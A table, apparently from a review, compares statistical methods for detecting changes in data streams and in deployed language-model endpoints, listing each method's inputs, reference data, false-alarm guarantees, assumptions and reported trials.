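| Sliding-window nearest-neighbour test | Any stream with a distance | At least one window without a change | Approximate ARL | Assumes none | No published trial found |
| Betting with a calibration set (Zhou and colleagues) | Any stream with usable features | Calibration set, 30 in the tests | Minimum ARL as the set grows | Assumes none | Edits to an AI scribe's notes, one known update |
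| Neural-network CUSUM (Gong and colleagues) | Streams of vectors | Large reference sample | ARL by simulation | Assumes none | None |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Response to one fixed prompt | About five days of hourly replies | None stated for the live rule | Compares the alarm statistic with its own recent variation | 189 endpoints, 37 suspected changes |
| Near-tied tokens | Responses to a few fixed prompts | 50 replies per prompt | Bound for each test, none for the live rule | Assumes independent replies | 53 endpoints, 8 detected changes |
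| Risk monitoring with few labels | Average loss | Labelled sample, then a few labels per step | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Assumes independent data, but the distribution may change | Question answering with a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Model disagreement (Nguyen and colleagues) | Likely errors of a classifier | Held-out data and a specially trained last layer | Rate per batch | Assumes none | None |
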